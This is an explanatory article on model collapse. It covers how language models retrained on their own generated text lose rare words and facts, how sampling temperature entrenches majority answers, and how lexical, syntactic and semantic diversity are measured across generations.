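# Loss of linguistic diversity and drift of factual content in language models retrained on their own text

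## How a language model is retrained on its own text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models on trillions of words. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of those words, but a growing share now comes from earlier language models. A generation is one round in which a model writes text and a model then trains on it, and a self-training loop is a series of generations. Such a loop can narrow the models' vocabulary and range of sentence structures, and it can change the factual claims in their text. Researchers call this damage model collapse, though they disagree about what counts as a collapse and how likely one is outside the laboratory.

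### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into each token's probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those scores, to make the token that came next in the training text a little more probable. Pre-training does this on a very large, mixed collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights with a smaller collection, such as encyclopedia articles or examples of good answers.

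At each step, a rule then picks one token. The choice of rule matters in a self-training loop because a token that is never picked cannot reach the next model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and ends with roughly the most probable whole sequence. Pure sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 1% turns up about once in a hundred draws. Slides from a 2026 University of Washington course show the difference on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues it with "the capital of France", while pure sampling produces "accordion Tuesday gravel". The example is exaggerated, but pure sampling does sometimes pick an unsuitable token, because a vocabulary contains thousands of them and their tiny probabilities add up.

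Two settings keep sampling away from them. Temperature, T, divides the scores before the conversion to probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

Here z(w) is the score of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 91%, 7% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 52%, 28% and 20%. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines nucleus sampling as drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. With p = 0.8, the 10% candidate is removed and the other two rise to about 78% and 22%.

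Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For each of the N tokens in the text, one takes the probability that the model gave to it, and then computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | tokens before it))

A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better on unseen human text, and Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), treats predicting such text as a basic test of a language model. On model-written text, low perplexity means only that the text is predictable, and it can be too predictable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, found that decoding for maximum probability produces text that is more probable and less diverse than human writing, while pure sampling produces text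 that is less probable. With a well-chosen p, nucleus sampling could match the average perplexity of human text, but it still never produces tokens below the cutoff.

### One turn of the loop

A typical experiment runs as follows.

1. Researchers train a starting model, usually numbered generation 0, on human text.
2. They prompt it, often with the openings of real documents, and collect what it writes at a chosen temperature or threshold.
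3. They may filter the output. A verifier, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides which texts stay.
4. They build the next training set from these texts and whatever older data they keep.
5. They train the next model on that set, measure it, and return to the second step with the new model as the writer.

A process is a self-training loop only if the model is trained on its own output. A fixed model can also be prompted to rephrase its own output repeatedly. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies that process and distinguishes it from model collapse, since no weights change and the variety of sentences may even increase.

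Much of the later disagreement depends on whether, in the fourth step, the new synthetic text replaces all earlier training data (replacement) or is added to it (accumulation). Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, regard training on the last model's output alone as a worst case that is unlikely in real applications. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two rules directly by training chains of small models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Prediction error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation under replacement, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, but it stayed level or fell under accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data at the start of the chain were model text.

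The synthetic share is the fraction of the training text that a model wrote. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture at round t as

D(t) = (1 − λ) D(0) + λ p(t)

where D(0) is the distribution of human text, p(t) that of the current model's text, and λ the synthetic share. Replacement sets λ to 1 at once. Accumulation raises it slowly: if each generation adds a batch as large as the original human collection, the share is 50% in the first generation and 90% in the ninth. The total amount of text grows as well, which no developer can afford for ever. A compromise is to let the pool grow but train each model on a sample of fixed size from it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this perhaps the more realistic rule, and report that test error appears to level off under it, though no one had proved that it must.

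Researchers must also decide where each model's weights start. Under restart, every generation begins from the same base model, so damage can pass down the chain only through the text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead gave each generation fresh random weights. Under continuation, each generation begins from its predecessor's weights and so inherits what the predecessor learned, including its mistakes. Continuation also keeps successive models close together, and some proofs that a retraining loop stays stable depend on that closeness. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model pre-trained this way, which limits how far those proofs apply to the industry.

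### Where such loops arise

The most familiar way for a model to be retrained on its own text is through the web, where developers collect much of their training text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the figure had risen by some 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, put the figure much lower, at 10% of a random sample of English pages from July 2026 and over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The estimates probably differ because the Pew team counted the pages that one detection program flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues combined two programs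 and corrected for their errors. The Pew study's restriction to English does not explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

Neither number measures how much of any model's training set is synthetic. Developers filter web pages before using them, and AI text is unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it makes up 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked. The web also mixes the output of many models, while most experiments follow successive generations of a single model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little work has examined the long-term effects of models training on one another's text.

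Developers also generate training text on purpose. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion weights for which a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing selected web documents, for example by turning a page into questions and answers. If all the generated text went into the 20-trillion-token mixture from which the model's training data came, about 40% of that mixture was synthetic. Rephrased text is tied to a source document, unlike freely generated text. The model that generates the text may also belong to another developer, in which case the new model is not, strictly speaking, trained on its own text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, lists both stronger open models and the company's own earlier models as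 sources of new synthetic data.

A third kind of loop uses a model's judgments as training feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model labels which of several answers is preferable, or scores answers directly while another model trains. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude produces conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses, all of which the company can use to train future versions of Claude. An earlier Anthropic post reported training a model to be harmless without human data on harmlessness. If the judging model and the model being trained make the same mistake, the feedback rewards it.

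### The experiment that named model collapse

The term "model collapse" comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024. They distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, a model loses information about the rare content in the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often varies far less.

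Their language experiment used OPT-125M, a model from Meta with 125 million weights, tiny by present standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on human test text from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, using a five-way beam search. They trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. Each later generation started from the same base model, the version that had scored best on human validation text. They ran each chain of generations five times.

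When later training sets contained no original text, the models' perplexity on the human test text worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, it worsened only slightly. However, the models that kept human text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human text. Over the generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences that the first model rated as highly probable, but a long tail of sequences that the first model would never have produced also appeared. Much of the output was repetitive, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

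The experiment's use of beam search makes its results harder to generalise to other retraining loops. Beam search favours probable continuations, so some of the narrowing may come from the decoding rule and would appear after a single generation. Researchers also disagree about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error on real data, error that grows without limit, vanishing variety, the loss of rare content, and the appearance of content foreign to the original data. By their reading of the preprint, perplexity in the OPT-125M chains rose, fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. On a base of 34, that would be roughly 4 to 17 points, less than the *Nature* paper reports. They count the result as collapse only in the sense that foreign content appeared. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper in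 favour of accumulation, so the critique is not neutral, but the definitions do vary, and a claim of model collapse is hard to interpret without knowing which degradation was measured.

### What can happen to a claim

Shumailov and colleagues printed a series of outputs that shows factual content drifting over successive generations of a model. The prompt concerns who designed and built medieval parish church towers. Generation 0 continues with an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". Generation 1 places a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, generation 5 produces a list of languages, and generation 9 describes jackrabbits with tails of various colours. One series proves little about how often this happens. It does show that false statements can appear before any retraining on generated text, because generation 0 had trained on no text from an earlier generation and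 still contradicted itself.

Retraining a model on its own text raises the questions of whether its range of language narrows over generations and whether retraining passes on, multiplies or removes false claims. Language and facts can change independently, since a model may repeat the same facts with a smaller vocabulary, or keep a rich vocabulary while its facts change.

Tracking claims requires finer categories than true and false. The church prompt contains the claim that a master mason and a small team of travelling masons typically did the work. A later model's text may keep this claim, perhaps in other words, omit it by describing the towers without mentioning who built them, or replace it with a different claim, for instance that monks did the building. The model may also withhold the claim by refusing to answer the question.

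When a claim is false, keeping it passes the error on, and the error multiplies if a larger share of the next generation's texts contains it. Omitting the claim removes the error from the text, while replacing it corrects the error only if the new claim is true. A test that counts only correct answers cannot distinguish a missing answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, because all three score zero. A model that omits a fact or refuses to answer may also still have the fact stored in its weights. It may leave the fact out of an essay but supply it when asked directly, or refuse one wording of a question but answer another. However, the next generation trains on the text, which cannot pass on a claim it does not contain, whatever the reason for the omission.

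## Why repeated sampling and refitting removes rare words and rare facts

A self-training loop can lose a word or a claim even if every model in it learns its training text perfectly, because a limited sample of text leaves out some rare items by chance. Sampling at a temperature below 1 speeds up this loss and favours whatever is already common. Neural networks also learn some patterns more easily than others, and over many generations this bias can move the text away from the human original. For idealised models, all of these effects can be calculated with short formulas.

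### Items that a sample leaves out

Suppose that a model mentions some fact in a share p of the texts it writes, and that the next model trains on n of these texts, drawn independently. The probability that none of them contains the fact is

P(absent) = (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 2,000, a sample contains two mentions on average, but about 13.5% of samples contain none. If the next model learns only the frequencies in its sample, it gives the missing fact a probability of zero and never writes it again. Under replacement, later models have no older text from which to relearn it.

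The fact's expected frequency stays the same, however. Of 100 such facts, each mentioned twice, about 13 or 14 disappear in the first generation, but the rest now average 2.3 mentions, so the expected total stays at 200. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the same for words and shows that under full replacement the process is identical to the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics. That model describes how a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers can die out or take over a population by chance. A word that fills k of the M places in a corpus eventually vanishes with probability 1 − k/M and otherwise takes over the whole corpus.

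The same rule applies to true and false answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its texts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 30%. After enough rounds of sampling and refitting, only one answer remains, and the probability that it is the correct one is 70%. Given 1,000 such questions, the last model in the chain would answer about 700 correctly every time and about 300 wrongly every time. Its average accuracy would match the first model's, because sampling alone favours neither correct nor wrong answers. But anyone who asked the first model a question several times would have seen conflicting answers and had a reason to doubt them, a warning the last model would no longer provide.

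### How fast chance works

Seddik and colleagues studied the end point of this process, which they call total collapse: after a given context, the model always produces the same token. They proved that total collapse is certain when each model trains only on its predecessor's text. The surviving token is token i with probability p(i), its share in the original distribution. To track the approach to this state they used S, the sum of the squared token probabilities, which is also the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. Its expected value after m generations is

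S(m) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m × (1 − S(0))

The chance that two draws differ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. The expected time to total collapse is at least of order n generations and at most of order n², and simulations suggest it is close to n. With n = 10 samples per generation, 52 possible tokens and S(0) = 0.1, the formulas give an expected time between 9 and 82 generations.

In these formulas, n is the number of training examples for one context, not for the whole corpus. A context such as "in the" may have millions of continuations in the training set, and would then take millions of generations to collapse. A context such as "The first organist of the church was" may have only a handful, and would collapse much sooner. Rare facts mostly appear in contexts with few examples. The proof treats each context separately, so it omits a neural network's ability to apply what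 it learned in one context to a similar one. It also assumes that refitting introduces no systematic error and that models sample at a temperature of 1.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, asked how long an individual word lasts. If a word occurs c times in the original corpus, it survives to generation k with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−c/k)

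A word with 1,000 occurrences has at least a 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations and at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000. For a word with two occurrences, the lower bound on the chance of surviving 10 generations is 18%, and the exact figure is about 29%. A word's survival time grows roughly in proportion to its original count.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow, while Seddik and colleagues describe total collapse as relatively fast. Both papers analyse the same process and differ mainly in how many examples they have in mind. Suresh and colleagues assume that each model reproduces the word frequencies in its sample exactly, draws words independently of context, and receives no human text after the start. They also tested their bounds on the Wikipedia articles that Shumailov and colleagues used, with a million generated tokens per generation, and the bounds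 held even for models that take the preceding words into account.

Rare items probably disappear faster in real text than they would under independent draws, because their occurrences cluster. An obscure name may occur thirty times in one article and nowhere else, so its survival depends on whether the next model's sample includes anything like that article. Its effective count is then closer to one than to thirty. Even so, over ten generations, sampling error mainly removes items that started with a few occurrences. If moderately common words also decline steadily in that time, something else is probably contributing.

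Riis repeatedly sampled and refitted a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the two words before it, starting from the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. When every generation replaced the whole corpus, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary remained after 12 generations, but only about 17% to 21% of the original three-word sequences. A sequence survives only if all its words survive and the model generates them in that order. Most facts also depend on a combination, such as a name with a date, so they are probably lost more easily than the words that express them. For example, the text could keep every composer's name and every year but lose a particular composer's birth year.

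Rare errors are as likely to be lost as rare facts. In a pilot test, Riis inserted unusual spellings into Austen's text at a rate of 0.5%. Over the generations, fewer of these variants remained and the standard spellings gained share, but rare words from the original text also disappeared. Chance alone would eliminate variants, but it would not increase the standard spellings' share on average. That increase may be luck or a side effect of the trigram model, which falls back on more common patterns when a pair of words is not in its training text.

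### What slows or stops the loss

Keeping some text from one generation to the next slows the loss, but the effect depends on where that text comes from. When Riis replaced only half of the corpus in each generation, 81% to 84% of the vocabulary survived the 12 generations. However, the kept half came from the current corpus, which had already lost words in earlier generations. According to Riis's theorem, the share of text replaced in each generation affects how soon a rare word disappears, but not the probability that it eventually does.

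Keeping the original human text in the training data has a stronger effect. Seddik and colleagues showed that if every generation trains on the original data together with its predecessor's output, the models do not, on average, end in total collapse. To guarantee that a model also stays close to the first generation, their proof requires the amount of synthetic data to be exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. This condition is sufficient but may well not be necessary. In one of their simulations, each model trained on ten samples drawn at random from the original data and the output of all earlier models. One of 100 chains reached total collapse within 500 generations.

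A developer with no human text to add could generate more synthetic text in each round. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe retraining as a random walk in which a larger sample means a smaller step. In their simplest case, each model estimates the average of a bell curve from its predecessor's output, and the expected squared error after T generations is

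1/n + Σ 1/n(t)

where n is the size of the original sample, n(t) is the size of the t-th synthetic sample, and the sum runs over the T − 1 synthetic rounds. With a fixed sample size the error grows without limit. If the sample doubles every generation, the error never exceeds 2/n, twice what the first model had. The sum stays finite only if the samples grow faster than in a straight line, which soon becomes expensive. If the estimation method has a substantial bias, they must grow faster still.

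### How a low temperature favours the leading answer

Developers often sample at a temperature below 1. For a question with two possible answers, this multiplies the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1/T. If the next model reproduces the new shares exactly and writes at the same temperature, the multiplication repeats. After t generations,

log-odds(t) = (1/T)^t × log-odds(0)

Suppose a question has a one-word answer, which the first model gets right 70% of the time. T is 0.7 and the number of samples is unlimited, so chance plays no part. The first row of the table shows how often the model gives the right answer in each generation under replacement. In the second row, the false answer starts at 70% and the right one at 30%. The third row repeats the first under accumulation, where each generation adds a batch as large as the original data.

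| Share of right answers, in % | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer leads, replacement | 70 | 77 | 85 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| False answer leads, replacement | 30 | 23 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Right answer leads, accumulation | 70 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 81 |

This operation corrects a minority error in the first row but entrenches a majority error in the second, because its effect depends only on which answer is more common. If the two answers were opposing views on a moral question, the same arithmetic would leave the minority view in fewer than 1% of texts by the fifth generation. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 would remove the minority answer completely in the second generation, when the leading answer's probability alone exceeds the threshold.

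Sharpening can raise average accuracy, which chance cannot do. Suppose the first model gives the right answer 70% of the time and a single wrong answer 30% of the time on 800 questions, and the reverse on another 200. Its average accuracy is 62%, which rises to close to 80% after five generations under replacement. A test that reported only this average would show an improvement, even though the models now gave the wrong answer almost every time on the 200 questions.

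The most probable answer also need not express the most common claim, because temperature acts on tokens rather than meanings. Suppose the right answer to a question is a country that some texts call "Holland" and others "Netherlands", each with a probability of 30%, and the wrong answer, "Belgium", has a probability of 40%. The first model is right 60% of the time, but "Belgium" is its most probable answer. At T = 0.7, the probability of "Belgium" rises to 54% by the third generation and 73% by the fifth. A false claim with one standard wording can therefore become more common than a true claim that people word in many ways. Longer answers are harder to calculate because the temperature acts again at every token.

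*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves long-run results for any number of possible outputs when the loop adds each new output to a growing dataset, as in the accumulation row of the table. Below a temperature of 1, the probabilities very likely concentrate on a few outputs, and on a single one if refitting is perfect. Accumulation therefore only delays this outcome unless enough outside data keeps arriving. Above a temperature of 1, the probabilities even out instead. At T = 1.4 under replacement, the probability of a right answer that starts at 70% falls to 65% in one generation and to 54% after five. A high temperature protects rare answers by erasing the information about which answers were common.

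At a sampling temperature of exactly 1, there is no systematic trend in either direction if the refitting errors average out to zero. Marchi and colleagues compare this case to a system on the edge of stability, which any small persistent error can destabilize. They think this case is especially unlikely on the public web, where many models contribute text and any of them may use a different temperature. Their results for other temperatures assume that each model closely matches its training data. No model can do this for every possible sentence, so they suggest interpreting the outputs as broad categories of text, some of which would disappear.

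Text can also be selected for something other than its probability. Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, in which models publish whatever they generate, from normative publication, in which a rule rewards quality, correctness or novelty. Under descriptive publication, the corpus eventually keeps only patterns that a model with a short memory could produce. Longer patterns can persist under normative rules that are suitably gradual. In a test with a five-symbol alphabet, the information carried by longer patterns fell almost to zero under the descriptive rule and settled at 2.57 of a possible 4.64 bits under the normative one. Riis's theorems concern models that work from word counts. They also take the quality standard as given, so they do not cover a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the writer.

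### The learner's own bias

The calculations so far assume that each model copies the frequencies in its training text exactly. A neural network only approximates them. It gives every token some probability, including tokens absent from its latest training set, and it fits some patterns better than others. How it handles gaps in the data depends on its architecture, its training method and what it learned before.

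Cognitive scientists worked on a similar problem before large language models existed. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from sentences that an earlier learner produced, and then produces sentences for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of ideal learners. Each one starts with a prior, P(h), which gives the probability of every hypothesis h about the language before the learner has seen any data. After seeing data d, the learner applies Bayes' rule,

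P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

then picks a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows longer, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h converges to the prior P(h). The language at the start of the chain has no lasting influence.

The core of the proof is that the prior stays the same from one learner to the next. If one learner's hypothesis follows the prior P(h), its data follow P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h), summed over hypotheses. The next learner's hypothesis then follows Σ P(h | d) P(d), summed over data, which equals P(h). If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the distribution of hypotheses along the chain approaches the prior from any starting point.

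Suppose two claims, A and B, compete, and learners lean towards A by 60 to 40. Each learner sees one statement from its predecessor, which matches the predecessor's belief 95% of the time. The first learner is certain of B. By the theorem's arithmetic, the chance that a learner holds A is 12% after one step, 40% after five and 53% after ten, and it settles at 60%. If each learner saw more statements, the chance would rise more slowly but still settle at 60%.

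The theorem requires that all learners share the same prior, that they know how their predecessors turn hypotheses into data, and that they choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their updated probabilities. If they always choose the most probable hypothesis instead, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of data. The chain must also be closed, because new evidence from the world in every generation would keep pulling learners towards it.

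Experiments with people support the prediction. Kalish found in *Iterated Learning* (2007) that chains of participants who learned the relation between two quantities from one another converged on their shared biases. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran similar chains with GPT-4. They told the model a man's current age, asked it to predict his total lifespan, drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and repeated the question. Over 12 rounds, the predictions settled into a stable distribution. Chains about coin flips drifted towards coins that nearly always land on the same side, as they do with people. GPT-4's weights never changed in these experiments, so they show what the model already expected but don't test the effect of retraining.

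Retraining departs from the theorem in several ways. Zhu and Griffiths note that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. Training also searches for one set of weights that fits the data well, which resembles choosing the most probable hypothesis more than drawing one at random. A model that learns from text written at a temperature of 0.7 has no correction for that temperature, which violates the assumption that learners know how the data arose. Continuation also leaves the generations without a common prior, so restart fits the theorem better. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used restart to test which linguistic structures decline. They call the link a structural correspondence and not a mathematical equivalence.

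The theorem nevertheless suggests that restarting each generation from the base model can restore either a truth or a falsehood, depending on what the base model learned in pre-training. If the base model already gives Graz as a composer's birthplace, it can supply that fact again after a generation whose training text happened to omit it. If it gives Vienna instead, and only the fine-tuning text mentions Graz, each round of retraining is another chance for the model to revert to Vienna.

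## Measuring lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity over six generations

Testing these predictions on real models requires measuring how varied their text is. Researchers measure lexical diversity (variety of words and short phrases), syntactic diversity (variety of sentence structures) and semantic diversity (variety of meaning) separately, because a text can describe many events with the same few words or one event with many different words. The first experiment to follow all three through a self-training loop found that vocabulary shrank, sentence structures usually became more uniform, and the spread of meanings hardly changed. Some of that pattern comes from how the measures work.

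### Counting words and phrases

Two invented texts of 15 words each show how the measures differ.

- Text A: "The fire destroyed the bridge. The court destroyed the letters. The frost destroyed the grapes."
- Text B: "Heavy rain flooded our cellar. The basement filled with water. Storms had soaked everything downstairs."

Text A reports three unrelated events in one sentence pattern. Text B reports a single event in three ways.

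The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Text A has 8 different words, so its ratio is 8/15, or 0.53. Text B never repeats a word, so its ratio is 1. Distinct-n is the same ratio for sequences of n words. Text A contains 12 pairs of neighbouring words, counting only within sentences. The pair "destroyed the" appears three times, so there are 10 different pairs and distinct-2 is 10/12, or 0.83. Its nine three-word sequences all differ, so its distinct-3 is 1.

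Other scores compare the outputs of a model with one another, as Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, explain. Self-BLEU is a common example. It borrows BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a sentence's words and phrases also occur in reference sentences, and uses the model's other sentences as the references. In "The fire destroyed the bridge", three of the five words (both uses of "the", and "destroyed") occur in the other two sentences, as does one of the four pairs. With single words and pairs, BLEU is

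√(3/5 × 1/4) ≈ 0.39

The other sentences of text A give the same value, so its Self-BLEU is 0.39, while text B scores 0 because its sentences share no words. A high value means repetition, so researchers often report 1 − Self-BLEU. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that the computation required grows with the square of the number of texts, which makes the score impractical for large collections.

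### Comparing meanings and structures

Lexical scores treat "cellar" and "basement" as unrelated. To measure semantic diversity, researchers convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. They then average the distance over all pairs of sentences:

semantic diversity = average of (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the three pairs in text A have similarities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and those in text B have similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Text A then scores 0.45 and text B scores 0.15, so the semantic ranking is the reverse of the lexical one.

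Syntactic diversity requires a parser, a program that labels each word's part of speech and links it to the word it depends on. In "The fire destroyed the bridge", each "the" depends on its noun and both nouns depend on the verb. The result is a dependency tree. A method called the Weisfeiler–Lehman graph kernel compares two such trees in steps:

1. It counts the labels in each tree, here two determiners, two nouns and one verb.
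2. It extends each label with the labels of the neighbouring words, so that "noun" becomes "noun linked to a determiner and a verb", and counts again.
3. It repeats the extension, usually a small fixed number of times, and compares the two trees' lists of counts.

Syntactic diversity is the average distance between these lists over all pairs of sentences. The sentences in text A have identical trees, so its syntactic diversity is zero.

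| Measure (higher means more varied) | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Syntactic diversity | 0 | above 0 |
| Semantic diversity (invented similarities) | 0.45 | 0.15 |

In real texts, too, the three kinds of diversity are partly independent. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared six models on five writing tasks and found that lexical diversity had almost no correlation with syntactic diversity (0.13) or semantic diversity (−0.14). Syntactic and semantic diversity were moderately correlated (0.55).

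Each measure has limitations. Shuffling all the words in a text does not change its type-token ratio. "It rained yesterday" and "Yesterday it rained" have the same dependency tree, so the syntactic score does not reflect the change in word order. Incoherent text can score as highly diverse. The measures also do not assess truth. Replacing "court" with "clerk" in text A would change the text's claim but not its lexical or syntactic scores.

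Average distances also change little when rare items disappear, which is how model collapse begins according to Shumailov and colleagues. Suppose 99% of sentences are 0.04 apart from one another, and the remaining 1% have unusual structures and are 0.10 from every other sentence. The average distance is about 0.041. If every unusual sentence disappears, it falls to 0.040, a drop of only 3%.

### How text length changes the result

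*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that the type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer because writers reuse words. In text A, the ratio is 0.80 for the first sentence, 0.60 for the first two and 0.53 for the first three, even though each sentence adds new words. Distinct-n has the same bias. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) warns that it penalizes models that write longer sentences, and proposes a version that adjusts for the expected number of different words.

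The simplest correction is to cut all texts to one length. Another is to compute the type-token ratio in short windows of fixed size and average the results. MTLD is the average number of words a text runs before this ratio falls below a threshold, which *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) sets at 0.72. In a self-training loop, the drawback of windows is that they miss repetition from one window to the next. If every window contains the same 80 words, each one looks varied even though the whole text uses only those 80.

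Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, observed a milder form of this in GPT-2 (124 million weights) after fine-tuning it on its own output for nine generations. With pure sampling, the average type-token ratio in 100-word windows rose from 0.746 to 0.841, but the number of different words in the full samples, which were tens of thousands of words long, fell by 43%. The model had lost many rare words but also used the most common ones less, with "the" falling from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words. The chance that two randomly drawn words match, which Seddik and colleagues used to track collapse, almost halved. By that measure the text had become more diverse, yet the model predicted human text much worse, with a perplexity 3.8 times as high as at the start.

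The size of the sample could reverse the result. In all five runs, the ninth generation used more different words than the starting model in samples of up to 1,000 words, but fewer in samples of 8,000 words or more. Distinct-2, distinct-3 and Self-BLEU hardly changed. A report that "lexical diversity fell" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the measure and the amount of text.

### Six generations of summaries, abstracts and stories

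Guo, Shang and colleagues measured lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity in a self-training loop in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), which a computational linguistics conference published in 2024. They used OPT-350M, a larger relative of the model in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, to get better text over the generations. The experiment used both restart and replacement, and each generation trained for five passes over its data.

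They ran the loop on three tasks that leave the writer increasing freedom:

- **News summaries.** The model receives a BBC article and writes a summary of about 28 tokens. The training set has 306,522 examples.
- **Scientific abstracts.** The model receives the title and first sentence of a computational linguistics paper and completes the abstract. The training set has 40,512 examples.
- **Stories.** The model receives a short prompt from a Reddit writing forum and writes a story of several hundred tokens. The training set has 272,600 examples.

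In each round, the model wrote a new text for every training prompt, so the synthetic training set had as many examples as the human one. Guo and colleagues measured diversity on separate test prompts. For the lexical scores, they cut summaries to 20 words, abstracts to 50 and stories to 150. For the syntactic and semantic scores, they drew 2,000 sentences at random, averaged the distances between all pairs (roughly two million), and repeated the draw five times.

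This study numbers its generations differently from Shumailov and colleagues. Its generation 1 trained on human text, and generation 2 was the first to train on synthetic text, so the six generations include only five rounds of training on model output. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Task and measure | Human text | Gen. 1 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, distinct-3 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
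| Summaries, syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 1.95 | 0.82 |
| Summaries, semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts, distinct-3 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 36.0 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts, syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.94 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts, semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 37.1 |
| Stories, distinct-3 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 38.6 |
| Stories, syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| Stories, semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 42.5 |

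The syntactic scores are much smaller than the semantic ones because the two measures have different scales, so only relative changes are comparable. The lexical scores are not comparable between tasks. Human stories have a type-token ratio of 2.23% and human summaries 7.36%, but each ratio is calculated over many pooled texts, and the total amount of text differs between tasks.

### How much of the loss came from retraining

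For stories, distinct-3 fell by 32 points between the human text and generation 6. About 26 of those points, or four fifths of the fall, came between the human text and generation 1, before any training on synthetic text. The remaining 6 points accumulated over five rounds of retraining. The drop from human text to generation 1 accounts for almost three fifths of the total fall for abstracts and about two fifths for summaries.

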